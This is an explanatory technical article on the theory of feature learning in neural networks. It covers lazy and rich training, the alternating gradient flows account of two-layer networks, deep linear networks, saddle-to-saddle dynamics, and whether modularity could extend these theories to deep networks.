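# Modularity and the theory of feature learning in deep neural networks

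## What feature learning and modularity mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training tunes until the function fits a set of examples. Feature learning is the part of training in which the network comes to represent useful properties of its input, such as a curve in an image, without anyone programming them in. Modularity is the degree to which the network divides into parts that do separate jobs. Researchers can already predict in some detail how certain small networks learn their features. One proposal is to treat larger networks as collections of small ones, which works only if larger networks divide in that way.

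### Networks and training

A network processes its input in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and their neurons' outputs, called activations, are the network's hidden representation of the input. A layer's activations can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where a direction is a weighted combination of neurons.

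A two-layer network has a single hidden layer. With n hidden neurons and input x it computes

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x)

where wᵢ holds the weights going into neuron i, aᵢ is the weight on its output and σ is the activation function. The output is a plain sum with one term per neuron. A deep network has several hidden layers, so most of its neurons reach the output only through other neurons.

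Training requires a measure of error, called the loss L. A standard choice is half the average squared difference between the target y(x) and the prediction f(x). The residual, y(x) − f(x), is the part of the target that the network does not yet predict. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change and takes a small step the opposite way. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights θ obey the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

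Experimenters can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. The position paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the obstacle to theory is therefore complexity rather than opacity. The architecture, data, loss and update rule are all visible, but they interact in nonlinear, high-dimensional ways.

### Lazy and rich training

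Two networks can fit the same examples by very different routes. In the lazy regime the weights barely move from their starting values θ₀, and a first-order approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) acts here as a fixed list of features, and training only adjusts the weight on each one. The result may be a complicated function of x, but the learning problem is linear regression, which statisticians understand very well. Feature learning means training in the rich regime, where the hidden representations change substantially to fit the task and the approximation fails.

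*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that scale largely determines which of the two occurs. If the network's output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α, weight changes of order 1/α are enough to fit the target. The gradient hardly changes over so short a distance, so the linear approximation stays accurate. In ReLU networks without bias terms, larger starting weights have the same effect as a larger α.

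Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment that shows the difference. A "teacher" network with three hidden ReLU neurons generates the targets, and a "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learns to match them. The inputs have two coordinates, so each neuron's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow in the plane and tracked during training. When the output multiplier is 0.1, the student's arrows grow and turn until they cluster around the teacher's directions. The arrows barely move when the multiplier is 30, although the loss still falls.

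Only the first student has found the structure that generated the data, and the training loss may not show this. Chizat and colleagues ran the original version of this experiment, varying the size of the starting weights instead of the multiplier. Both kinds of student reached a training loss near zero, but they performed differently on new data. With 100-dimensional inputs, test error rose as the starting weights grew, then levelled off at exactly the error of the linear approximation.

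Chizat and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A widened VGG-11 network classified 89.7% of test images correctly under ordinary training and 61.7% in the lazy regime. For a widened ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. A simpler method that uses random, untrained features had reached 84.2%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the lazy networks fitted even their training images badly, a numerical problem that better design can reduce. They cite a specially built lazy network that scored 77.4%, which is still well below the networks that learn features.

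Width also affects whether a network learns features, but does not determine it alone. Early theories of infinitely wide networks described the lazy regime because the final-layer weights were scaled by 1/√n, where n is the width. Scaling them by 1/n instead forces the hidden weights to move further, so features develop even at infinite width.

Starting with weights very close to zero takes a network further into the rich regime. The loss then tends to fall in sudden drops separated by long plateaus, as the network learns one component of the task after another. The plateaus occur near saddles, points where the gradient is zero but moving in some direction would still lower the loss. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of this process in two-layer networks that predicts which feature the network learns next and when.

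### Features, circuits and modules

The word "feature" has two meanings in this literature, and Kunin and colleagues discuss both. The first comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, where a feature is something in the network that corresponds to a concept a person could recognise. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) treat features as directions in a layer's activation space. Their examples include neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curves at a particular orientation.

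The other meaning comes from learning theory and uses the neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how far a training step on input x′ shifts the output on input x. Under this definition, a network is learning features if its kernel changes during training. The definition is exact but doesn't identify the features, whereas the interpretability definition describes the features but is inexact. The two agree in the student–teacher experiment, since the kernel changes and the student's new directions are clearly the teacher's. For large networks, nobody has an exact definition that also identifies the features, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem. They note that the definitions share a minimum requirement, which is that the hidden activations on a given input must move away from their initial values.

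Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weights between them. In InceptionV1, they could trace from the weights how a detector for cars uses detectors for wheels and windows.

"Module" is harder to define. In their survey *Modularity in Deep Learning*, Sun and Guyon (2023) found no definition that every field accepts, though the definitions share the idea that a modular thing can be broken down into sub-entities. They distinguish the modularity of data, of tasks and of models, which is useful because a task may split into sub-tasks even when the network that solves it does not. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a stricter definition, in which the elements of a module connect strongly with one another and weakly with the rest of the system, and a typical module is specialised and largely autonomous.

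Salatiello also defines a model as modular if it can be written as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where the mᵢ are the modules and φ combines them. This formula alone rules out very little, since every two-layer network satisfies it with each neuron as a module and addition as φ. The words "specialised" and "autonomous" narrow the definition, so a module in the useful sense is a part of a network that performs one sub-task largely without the rest. A circuit need not be a module, since its neurons may also serve other circuits.

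Structural and functional modularity are easy to confuse. A network has structural modularity if its weights form groups with many connections within each group and few between groups. It has functional modularity if removing one part damages one sub-task and leaves the others intact. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built a small network with a good deal of structural modularity but little functional modularity.

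Béna and Goodman's network had two halves of 25 neurons each, and each half received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether both had the same parity (both odd or both even). The halves could divide the work, each recognising its own digit and sending the other a single bit for odd or even. Béna and Goodman connected every neuron to all the others in its half but to only a fraction p of those in the other half. They measured structure with Q, a standard statistic that compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected from random wiring. For this network Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), which runs from 0 when the halves are fully connected to 0.5 when they are completely separate.

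The halves were still only weakly specialised at Q above 0.4, when fewer than 70 of the 625 possible connections remained in each direction. Specialisation rose sharply only as Q neared its maximum. This is one toy network on one artificial task, but a single counterexample is enough to show that modular wiring does not guarantee modular function. Béna and Goodman also cite studies in which specialised function appears without modular wiring. Counting connections is therefore a poor way to find the modules that a theory of learning would need.

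Superposition makes modules even harder to find. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A module in such a network might still exist as a subspace, a set of directions in activation space, that does not correspond to any particular group of neurons.

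### The open question

Kunin and colleagues call the restriction to two layers the main limitation of their theory. The restriction comes from how neurons interact during training. In a two-layer network, neurons affect one another's training only through the residual, and a neuron whose weights are still close to zero contributes almost nothing to it. Many neurons can therefore develop side by side without interfering. In a deep network, however, a neuron's input depends on the layers below and its effect on the output depends on the layers above, and all of these layers are changing at once.

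They suggest that an extension to deep networks may have to draw on theories of modularity. They make this suggestion in half a sentence and do not develop it, though they cite work on gated networks and on circuits in transformers, the networks behind language models. The idea is appealing because, if a deep network consisted of modules that influenced one another almost entirely through the residual, each module might play the role that a neuron plays in the two-layer theory. For that to work, trained networks must contain modules that learn more or less independently, and evidence that modules exist does not show that they learn this way.

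Simon and colleagues put solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning first in their list of open directions. The two main models that theorists can solve today each capture only half of this. Deep linear networks, which drop the activation function, have complicated training dynamics but can compute only linear functions of the input. Lazy networks can compute nonlinear functions, but their features never change. Simon and colleagues also list compositionality, the idea that complex computations arise from simpler, modular sub-mechanisms, among the often unstated assumptions of interpretability that need a formal basis. A theory of learning ought to establish when this assumption holds. Daniel Kunin, James Simon and Dhruva Karkada co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent evidence about the state of the field.

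Modularity matters to interpretability researchers because, if a network has parts they can understand separately, the work of understanding the whole grows with the number of parts rather than the number of combinations. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine individually. Sun and Guyon observe that model editing, the practice of correcting one learned behaviour while leaving the others alone, also assumes that sub-tasks are separable. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) traces the idea, which predates deep learning, to Herbert Simon's "near-decomposability", the claim that complex systems made of interconnected modules can adapt quickly because a change in one module leaves the others undisturbed.

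Theorists disagree about how to extend the theory past two layers, and some of their proposals need no modules. One view is that the staged picture also holds for deep networks, which move from saddle to saddle, adding one unit at a time. Other proposals explain depth layer by layer. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) argues that a layer starts to learn only once the layer below it has a decent representation. In proposals that do rely on modules, the modules may be pathways from input to output, through chosen layers or units, that compete during training to fit the data. Modules might instead be a response to pressures such as noise, a penalty on connections, or changing goals. The last two produced modular networks in simulations that Salatiello reviews. Modules might also mirror the data, with one for each skill the data require. A competing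 view rejects all three accounts of modules, holding that trained networks are too entangled to have any, since their features overlap and share neurons.

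## How two-layer networks learn features one at a time

Alternating gradient flows (AGF) is an algorithm that approximates the training of a two-layer network whose weights start close to zero. Kunin and colleagues built it by replacing training in which every weight changes at once with two simpler processes that alternate. While the loss sits on a plateau, neurons with tiny weights turn towards useful directions. Once one of them has grown large, the loss drops and the weights of the large neurons settle at new values. AGF predicts the height of each plateau and the time of each drop, which are easy to compare with a real training run.

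### Dormant and active neurons

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and outgoing weights aᵢ, together written θᵢ, and adds fᵢ(x; θᵢ) = aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) to the output. AGF requires an activation function with σ(0) = 0, such as ReLU, tanh or squaring, so that a neuron with zero weights adds nothing. The weights start as random numbers of typical size α, and the theory concerns the limit as α goes to zero.

A neuron is dormant while its size ‖θᵢ‖ is close to zero, and active otherwise. If the dormant neurons are exactly zero and the active ones have reached a minimum of the loss on their own, the gradient is zero for every weight in the network. Each of the 2^H ways to divide H neurons into dormant and active can produce a saddle of this kind. Training begins near the saddle where every neuron is dormant.

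What happens near a saddle depends on the utility of each dormant neuron:

U(θᵢ) = E[⟨fᵢ(x; θᵢ), r(x)⟩]

Here E is the average over inputs and r(x) is the residual that the active neurons leave. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is ordinary multiplication for a network with one output. Utility is high when the neuron's contribution tends to have the same sign as the residual and to be large where the residual is large.

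Dormant neurons contribute almost nothing to the residual, so under gradient flow each one performs gradient ascent on its own utility, and the theory can treat them separately.

### Why neurons turn before they grow

A neuron's weights have a direction, θ̄ = θ/‖θ‖, and a size, ‖θ‖. Near zero the utility scales as a power κ of the size, so that halving all the weights divides the utility by 2^κ. For a linear or ReLU neuron κ is 2, because the output multiplies an incoming weight by an outgoing one. For a neuron that squares its input κ is 3. Leaving out the learning rate, the two parts change as

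dθ̄/dt = ‖θ‖^(κ−2) · P∇U(θ̄)

d‖θ‖/dt = κ‖θ‖^(κ−1) · U(θ̄)

where P removes the part of the gradient that would change the length of θ̄. The equation for size contains one more factor of ‖θ‖. When a ReLU neuron has size 0.001, its direction changes at ordinary speed and its size about a thousand times more slowly. It can turn all the way to a useful direction while it is still too small to affect the output. This is also why treating the residual as constant during a plateau is reasonable.

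How nearly the neuron has finished turning by the time it becomes large depends on κ. When κ = 2, the neuron takes time proportional to log(1/α) to grow from size α to size 1, while the time it takes to turn does not depend on α. The share of the plateau spent turning therefore goes to zero as α shrinks. When κ = 3, both times are proportional to 1/α, so the share does not go to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that alignment is effectively instantaneous only when κ = 2. For higher κ they usually still assume it, which gives a lower bound on the length of the plateau rather than an exact value.

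### The jump time and the loop

To find out when a neuron becomes active, AGF adds up its utility over time. The accumulated utility is

S(t) = ∫₀ᵗ κU(θ̄(s)) ds

With κ = 2, the neuron's size is ‖θ(0)‖·exp(S(t)), so it reaches 1 when S reaches the threshold log(1/‖θ(0)‖). With κ = 3, the threshold is 1/‖θ(0)‖ − 1. For a neuron that starts at size 0.001, these thresholds are about 6.9 and 999. The jump time is when the first neuron crosses its threshold.

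An example with two neurons shows why the drops are separate. Both have κ = 2, start at size 0.001, and have already turned to directions with utilities 0.5 and 0.25. The neuron with utility 0.5 reaches size 1 at t ≈ 6.9, when the other has grown only to about 0.03. A neuron's contribution to the output scales with the square of its size, so the other neuron adds about a thousandth as much at that point. Smaller starting weights make the steps sharper. If both neurons had started at 0.000001, the other would add only about a millionth as much when the first reached size 1.

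The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Each dormant neuron changes direction to increase its utility, and the algorithm keeps a running total of its accumulated utility.
2. The first neuron to reach its threshold becomes active. The others keep their current directions and sizes for the next round.
3. The active neurons follow gradient flow on the loss together until they reach a minimum. The new neuron starts from the direction it has just found, and the older ones start from where they last settled.
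4. The algorithm computes the new residual, which gives every remaining dormant neuron a new utility function, and returns to step 1.

Step 3, which Kunin and colleagues call cost minimisation, produces the sudden drop in loss that follows the plateau in steps 1 and 2. The loop ends when no dormant neurons remain or when the whole network has reached a local minimum. Gradient flow in step 3 can carry an active neuron back towards zero, where it becomes dormant again.

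### Where AGF is exact

Kunin and colleagues have proved that AGF converges to gradient flow in one setting, the diagonal linear network. This regression model predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …, with each coefficient written as a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Each coefficient acts as a neuron that receives only its own input coordinate. In the neuron's best direction, uᵢ and vᵢ have equal magnitude and their signs move βᵢ in the direction that lowers the loss. The maximum utility is half the absolute value of the loss gradient with respect to βᵢ. Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion had already worked out which coefficients gradient flow switches on, and when, as the starting weights go to zero. The convergence proof shows that AGF produces the same sequence in that limit, under a mild technical condition on the inputs. A coefficient must return to zero before it can change sign, which is an example of a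 neuron becoming dormant again.

For fully connected linear networks, which compute f(x) = AWx for two weight matrices A and W, the correspondence is a conjecture. AGF predicts that such a network builds up its overall matrix one rank at a time, and Kunin and colleagues give formulas for the loss levels and jump times. Their simulations fit the formulas well. Individual neurons mean little in this network, because one can mix them with any invertible matrix G, replacing W by GW and A by AG⁻¹, without changing what the network computes. The theory therefore tracks orthogonal directions in the hidden layer's activation space, which the network learns one at a time, instead of individual neurons.

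AGF also reproduces an earlier analysis of a simplified transformer that learns to do linear regression from examples in its input. The transformer has only attention heads, the units that combine information from different positions in a sequence, and no nonlinear activation. Each head behaves like a neuron with κ = 3. The heads learn the principal components of the data one at a time, starting with the one with the largest variance.

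No proof covers two-layer networks in general. Kunin and colleagues say that the correspondence may fail in more general settings and testing it is hard because both the starting weights and the learning rate must go to zero.

### An example: modular addition

Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number p, like hours on a clock. With p = 20, 17 + 5 gives 2. Interpretability researchers had found that networks trained on this task represent numbers as waves, but nobody had explained why the waves appear in a particular order. Kunin and colleagues used AGF to explain the order for a two-layer network whose neurons square their input.

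Each number a is encoded as a fixed list of p values, the template x, shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives the template shifted by a and by b, and must output the template shifted by a + b. Fourier analysis splits the template into cosine waves, and the coefficient x̂[k] measures the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the p entries. In the demonstration, p is 20, the network has 18 hidden neurons, and the template contains waves at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5.

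Each neuron has weights u for the first input, v for the second and w for the output. It adds the two weighted inputs, squares the result and multiplies it by w. Squaring matters because it produces a product of something that depends on a and something that depends on b. If both are waves, with angles A and B, the identity

cos A · cos B = ½cos(A + B) + ½cos(A − B)

shows that the product contains a wave in the sum a + b, which is what the task requires.

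The utility of a dormant neuron is a sum with one term per frequency. The term for frequency k is proportional to |x̂[k]|³ and to the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency, so a neuron whose three weight vectors have different frequencies has zero utility. The neuron's total size is fixed during this step, and its utility is highest when all of that size is in the frequency with the largest coefficient. Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility has no other local maxima. The maximum for frequency k is √(2/(27p³))·|x̂[k]|³, or about 3.04, 0.38 and 0.05 for the three frequencies in the demonstration. The coefficient is cubed because the two inputs and the target each contribute one factor of it.

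A single neuron also produces unwanted terms, such as the wave in a − b. Six or more neurons with the same frequency can cancel these terms by having different phases. This step of the analysis assumes that a whole group of neurons activates together, whereas AGF activates one neuron at a time. Kunin and colleagues prove that the group keeps its shared frequency during cost minimisation and can lower the loss by at most |x̂[k]|²/p. After k frequencies have been learned, the loss is therefore the sum of |x̂|²/p over the remaining frequencies.

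| Frequencies learned | Loss on the plateau | Earliest time of the next drop, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6.5625 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5625 | 8 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.3125 | 64 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0 | – |

The times in the table are lower bounds, counted from the start of training, and they scale as 1/|x̂|³. Halving a coefficient quarters its contribution to the loss but multiplies the minimum wait by eight. The weakest wave accounts for about 5% of the initial loss, yet its minimum wait is 64 times that of the strongest.

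When Kunin and colleagues ran AGF numerically from the same starting weights as gradient descent, the two agreed closely. Their theorems don't cover this demonstration, because they assume that p is odd and that the network has at least 3p neurons, which would be 60 here. This is probably harmless, because an odd p avoids a complication at frequency p/2, which this template doesn't contain, and the template's three frequencies need only 18 neurons, six for each.

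By the end of training, the neurons have split into three groups by frequency. The groups also learn independently, because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal, meaning that their product averages to zero over all pairs of inputs. The cross terms between groups in the squared error therefore vanish, leaving a separate loss for each frequency, so changes in one group don't affect the gradients of the others. Each group performs one sub-task without the rest, so it counts as a module even though all the neurons share one hidden layer. This separation depends on the exact symmetry of the task. If the groups' outputs were not orthogonal, each new group would change the residual for the older ones, and they would have to readjust.

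### Smooth loss curves

On natural data the loss often falls smoothly, even from very small starting weights. Kunin and colleagues raise this as an objection to their own theory. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of several widths on part of CIFAR-10. In narrow networks the loss fell in steps, which AGF tracked closely. In wider networks the steps merged into a smooth decline, and AGF matched the loss less closely.

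Their explanation is that many neurons in a wide network reach their thresholds in quick succession, so one drop is still under way when the next begins. Many small steps can then add up to a smooth curve, which other researchers have used to explain why the loss of large models falls steadily with scale. The gradual change with width fits this explanation. But it also suggests a limit on AGF's predictions, because the algorithm has to finish each round of cost minimisation before it can compute the next utility. If the rounds overlap, as the explanation implies they do in the wide networks usually used in practice, the residual changes while the dormant neurons are still turning, and the predicted order and timing may be wrong.

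Kunin and colleagues also point to two-layer networks whose plateaus AGF does not capture. In some student–teacher experiments, the loss drops because of a change across the whole population of neurons, and no single neuron leaves dormancy.

### How much data the features require

AGF averages over all possible inputs, so it does not address how many examples a network needs. Theorists have studied this question with multi-index models, in which the target depends on a high-dimensional input only through a few directions. No method can learn such a target in d dimensions from fewer than roughly d examples, and early guarantees for two-layer networks required about d² examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that about d examples and d² computing time are enough, up to small factors. Their neurons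 start out nearly independent, as in AGF, and each one turns towards the directions that stand out most in the data. Training the first layer for too long turns every neuron to the most dominant direction, so the network misses the others, while stopping too early leaves noise from the limited data. They therefore stop training the first layer at an intermediate time and then train the second. The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a polynomial target, and it excludes "staircase" targets, in which some directions become detectable only after the network has found others.

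Features can also appear one at a time as the amount of data grows. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that are sums of functions of separate directions, where the i-th direction has a weight proportional to 1/i^γ. The i-th direction becomes detectable at about i^(2γ)·d examples, so with γ = 1, finding the tenth direction takes about a hundred times as much data as finding the first. As the dataset grows, the error therefore alternates between plateaus and drops, much as AGF's loss does over training time. These targets are hierarchical only in that some directions matter more than others. None of the functions takes another's output as its input, so the targets lack the kind of structure that would call for a deep network.

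### What changes with depth

The gradient shows why neurons in a two-layer network interact only through the residual. With a single output, gradient flow moves the incoming weights of neuron i in the direction

E[r(x) · aᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x]

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Apart from the residual, everything in this expression belongs to the data or to neuron i itself. Now add a second hidden layer, so that the output is a sum of terms cⱼσ(zⱼ), where zⱼ is the sum over i of bⱼᵢσ(wᵢ·x). The weights of the same first-layer neuron now move in the direction

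E[r(x) · (Σⱼ cⱼσ′(zⱼ)bⱼᵢ) · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x]

A sum over all second-layer neurons replaces the neuron's own output weight aᵢ. Each term depends on later weights that are also changing, and through zⱼ it can depend on all the other first-layer neurons. So two first-layer neurons can influence each other even while the residual stays constant.

In AGF, the utility function stays fixed throughout a plateau, so we can predict which feature the network will learn next. This may not be possible in a deeper network, because the first-layer features can change while a second-layer neuron is turning towards the most useful combination of them. The utility function can therefore change before any neuron has become active.

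Small weights in several layers also slow each other's growth. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, illustrate this with a chain that multiplies its input by one weight after another. Suppose r of the weights start at the same small value w and the rest start at ordinary size. The gradient for each small weight contains the product of the other small weights, so w grows at a rate proportional to w^(r−1). The small weights take about 4.6 units of time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 if there are two of them, 990 if there are three and 500,000 if there are four.

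Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same scaling holds for the first plateau in deep networks with smooth activation functions. If the first r layers start at scale ε, the plateau's length is proportional to log(1/ε) for r = 2 and to 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. The number of layers that start at ordinary size affects only the constant of proportionality. They set the constants from a few training runs on CIFAR-10 images and MNIST handwritten digits, and the formula then predicted the other escape times well. AGF's threshold has the same form, with κ in place of r, so AGF's account of timing seems to carry over to deep networks, at least for the first plateau.

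Predicting which feature comes first is harder. Rawal and DeWeese show that when a network with a single output learns a target made of several features, it leaves the first plateau in a single escape, with all of the features growing together in fixed proportions. Near zero, a smooth activation function is almost linear, so the network responds only to the correlation between the target and the input. That correlation is a single vector that blends the features, so the direction with the highest utility need not match any one of them. The result also covers two-layer networks, so depth is not the cause. Their theorem does not cover the plateaus after the first escape.

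*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to AGF, shows what a deep network could gain from being modular. It extends the modular-addition analysis to sequences of k elements from any finite group, a set of reversible operations such as rotations or the moves of a Rubik's Cube. Two-layer networks again learn one component at a time, with the group's irreducible representations (its basic building blocks) taking the place of frequencies. But the number of neurons they need grows exponentially with k. For addition modulo 20, the paper's formula gives 60 neurons for two numbers and more than five million for sixteen.

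Marchetti and colleagues also construct a deep network that combines neighbouring elements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on. Each combining unit is a copy of the two-layer network for two elements. For sixteen numbers, the network has four levels and fifteen units, with 900 hidden neurons in total. Each irreducible representation passes from level to level without mixing with the others, so the network is modular both by position in the sequence and by irreducible representation.

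They chose these weights by hand and do not prove that gradient descent would find them. In one experiment with recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time, training did produce weights that were approximately separated by component. They count this as partial evidence and call an AGF-style theory for recurrent and deep networks "a major open challenge". AGF could describe how a single combining unit learns if its inputs were fixed. The difficulty in the pairwise network is that a second-level unit takes its inputs from first-level units, which are also learning. If all the weights start close to zero, those inputs do too, and the second-level unit has almost nothing to learn from until the first-level units have made progress.

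## The view that deep networks also learn one unit at a time

On one view, deep networks learn in stages, as two-layer networks do. A deep network that starts with small weights moves from one saddle point to the next and adds one unit at each step. The unit may be a neuron, an attention head or, in a linear network, a direction. If so, a theory of deep networks would not need modules. Deep linear networks provide the clearest support for this view because theorists can solve their training exactly.

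### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network can compute only linear functions, but its training dynamics are nonlinear because the gradient for each weight matrix depends on all the other weight matrices. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the equations for these training dynamics when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

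With such inputs, the correlations between inputs and target outputs contain everything the network can learn. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into modes. Each mode pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output, and its strength s measures the correlation between them. If the task is to list the properties of living things, for example, a strong mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish.

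Take a network with one hidden layer. Let a be the strength of the connection from a mode's input direction to the hidden layer, and b the strength from there to its output direction. Measuring time in units of one over the learning rate, gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

where s − ab is the part of the mode that the network has not yet learned. If a and b start equal, their product u = ab obeys

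du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because little remains to be learned. The time to get from u₀ to u is

t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

Starting from u = 0.001, a mode of strength 3 reaches half its final size at t ≈ 1.33 and a mode of strength 1 at t ≈ 3.45. When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has grown only to about 0.014, so the loss falls in two separate steps.

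The modes grow independently here because each one starts with its own hidden direction, orthogonal to the others. When the weights start out random, the modes compete at first, which pushes their hidden directions apart. Saxe and colleagues found that the exact curves still approximated learning well in linear networks trained from small random weights. A network with tanh activations behaved similarly on the same task, though they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

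For a network with D weight matrices, the equation becomes

du/dt = D · u^(2 − 2/D) · (s − u)

This assumes that a mode starts with the same strength in every layer, and that its output directions in one layer match its input directions in the next. Setting D = 2 gives the earlier equation. In that example, each layer started at a strength of about 0.032. If a third layer starts at the same strength, the two modes reach half their size at times of about 10.3 and 30.8. The order is unchanged, but the gap between them grows from 2 units of time to 20.

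### How depth lengthens the plateaus

AGF's threshold for activating a dormant neuron shows how quickly the delay increases with κ, where utility scales as the weights' size to the power κ. In a plain stack of linear or ReLU layers, every path from input to output multiplies one weight per layer, so near zero, κ for the whole network equals the number of weight layers. For a starting norm r, Kunin and colleagues derived a threshold of log(1/r) when κ = 2 and (r^(2−κ) − 1)/(κ − 2) when κ is larger.

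The delay is longer than the threshold alone implies, because spreading a fixed total norm over more layers also lowers the utility. The last column of the table accounts for this in a chain of single weights like Rawal and DeWeese's, with a target of strength 1 and a constant residual.

| Order κ | Threshold for a starting norm of 0.01 | Time for the chain to reach norm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
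| 3 | 99 | 171 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 20,000 |

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, proved a counterpart of AGF's threshold for deep homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. While the weights are tiny, they follow gradient ascent on the correlation between the network's output and the target. This correlation corresponds to the utility in AGF but, unlike in a two-layer network, does not split into one term per neuron.

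The weights turn towards a direction w* that is a stationary point of the correlation at fixed norm. A network that starts in this direction with norm δ escapes after a time of about

1 / (L(L − 2) · N · δ^(L−2))

for L above 2, where N is the correlation at w*. For small δ this is AGF's threshold divided by L times N, so the same formula holds with the whole network in place of the neuron. The network then approaches a saddle that w* determines, provided its path stays bounded and converges.

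The proof ends at that first saddle. It also excludes ReLU networks, whose gradients change abruptly, although Kumar and Haupt saw similar behaviour in ReLU experiments. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies the same first escape in ReLU networks and finds a bias towards low-rank weights, which use few independent directions.

Long plateaus require small weights in many layers, and depth alone does not produce them. When Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on MNIST, the number of steps needed levelled off as depth increased, which seems to contradict the account above. This happened because they started each mode at a strength of 0.001 across the whole network, whatever the depth. With 99 weight matrices, each layer must then start at a strength of about 0.93, which is not small. They also tuned the learning rate for each depth.

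### Smaller networks inside larger ones

The linear solution says little about other architectures. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, offer a more general account of what a network computes on each plateau. They consider any layer whose output is a sum over H units,

φ(z; u₁)v₁ + φ(z; u₂)v₂ + … + φ(z; u_H)v_H

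where z is the output of the layers below, and uᵢ and vᵢ are the weights of unit i. A unit can be a neuron, an attention head or a convolutional kernel, which is a small filter that a network applies at every position in an image. Further layers may process the sum.

Their first theorem concerns fixed points, where the gradient is zero. Every fixed point of a network with H − 1 units reappears in the network with H units, where it computes exactly the same function. There are four ways to add the extra unit:

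- Copy an existing unit and divide its outgoing weights between the original and the copy. This works for any φ.
- Add a unit with zero weights, if such a unit outputs nothing.
- Give the new unit incoming and outgoing weights proportional to those of an existing unit, and reduce the existing unit's outgoing weights to compensate. This requires a φ that scales in proportion to u, as with ReLU.
- Combine the weights of several existing units, if φ is linear in u.

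In each case, the gradients in the wider network are either zero or combinations of gradients that were already zero. Adding units one layer at a time extends the result to networks of any depth. A narrow network's best solution is therefore still a fixed point of the wider network, but it is usually a saddle, because the extra units provide a way to lower the loss.

The second theorem describes paths between these saddles. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical. Zero weights stay zero, and the proportional and linear relations persist under the same conditions on φ as before. Weights that satisfy such a relation form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow never leaves and on which the network behaves like a narrower one.

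In each stage of training, the network starts near a saddle where it computes a function that h units could compute. It leaves along a surface where it acts like a network with h + 1 units and approaches a fixed point there, which is the next saddle. Each plateau thus corresponds to a solution that a smaller network of the same kind could express. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their list of fixed points is complete, so a plateau alone does not prove that the network is at one of them.

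### When training follows this route

The two theorems establish that the route exists in deep networks, but not that training follows it. Training follows the route only if one part of the weights grows much faster than the rest. Zhang and colleagues analyse two ways this can happen, both in two-layer networks.

In linear networks, different modes grow at different times because their strengths in the data differ. Suppose the weights start at size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂. When the weights along the first mode reach ordinary size, those along the second have size of about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). With ε = 0.001, this is 0.01 if the second mode is a third as strong as the first, but 0.5 if it is nine-tenths as strong. In the latter case, the plateau between the two modes almost disappears.

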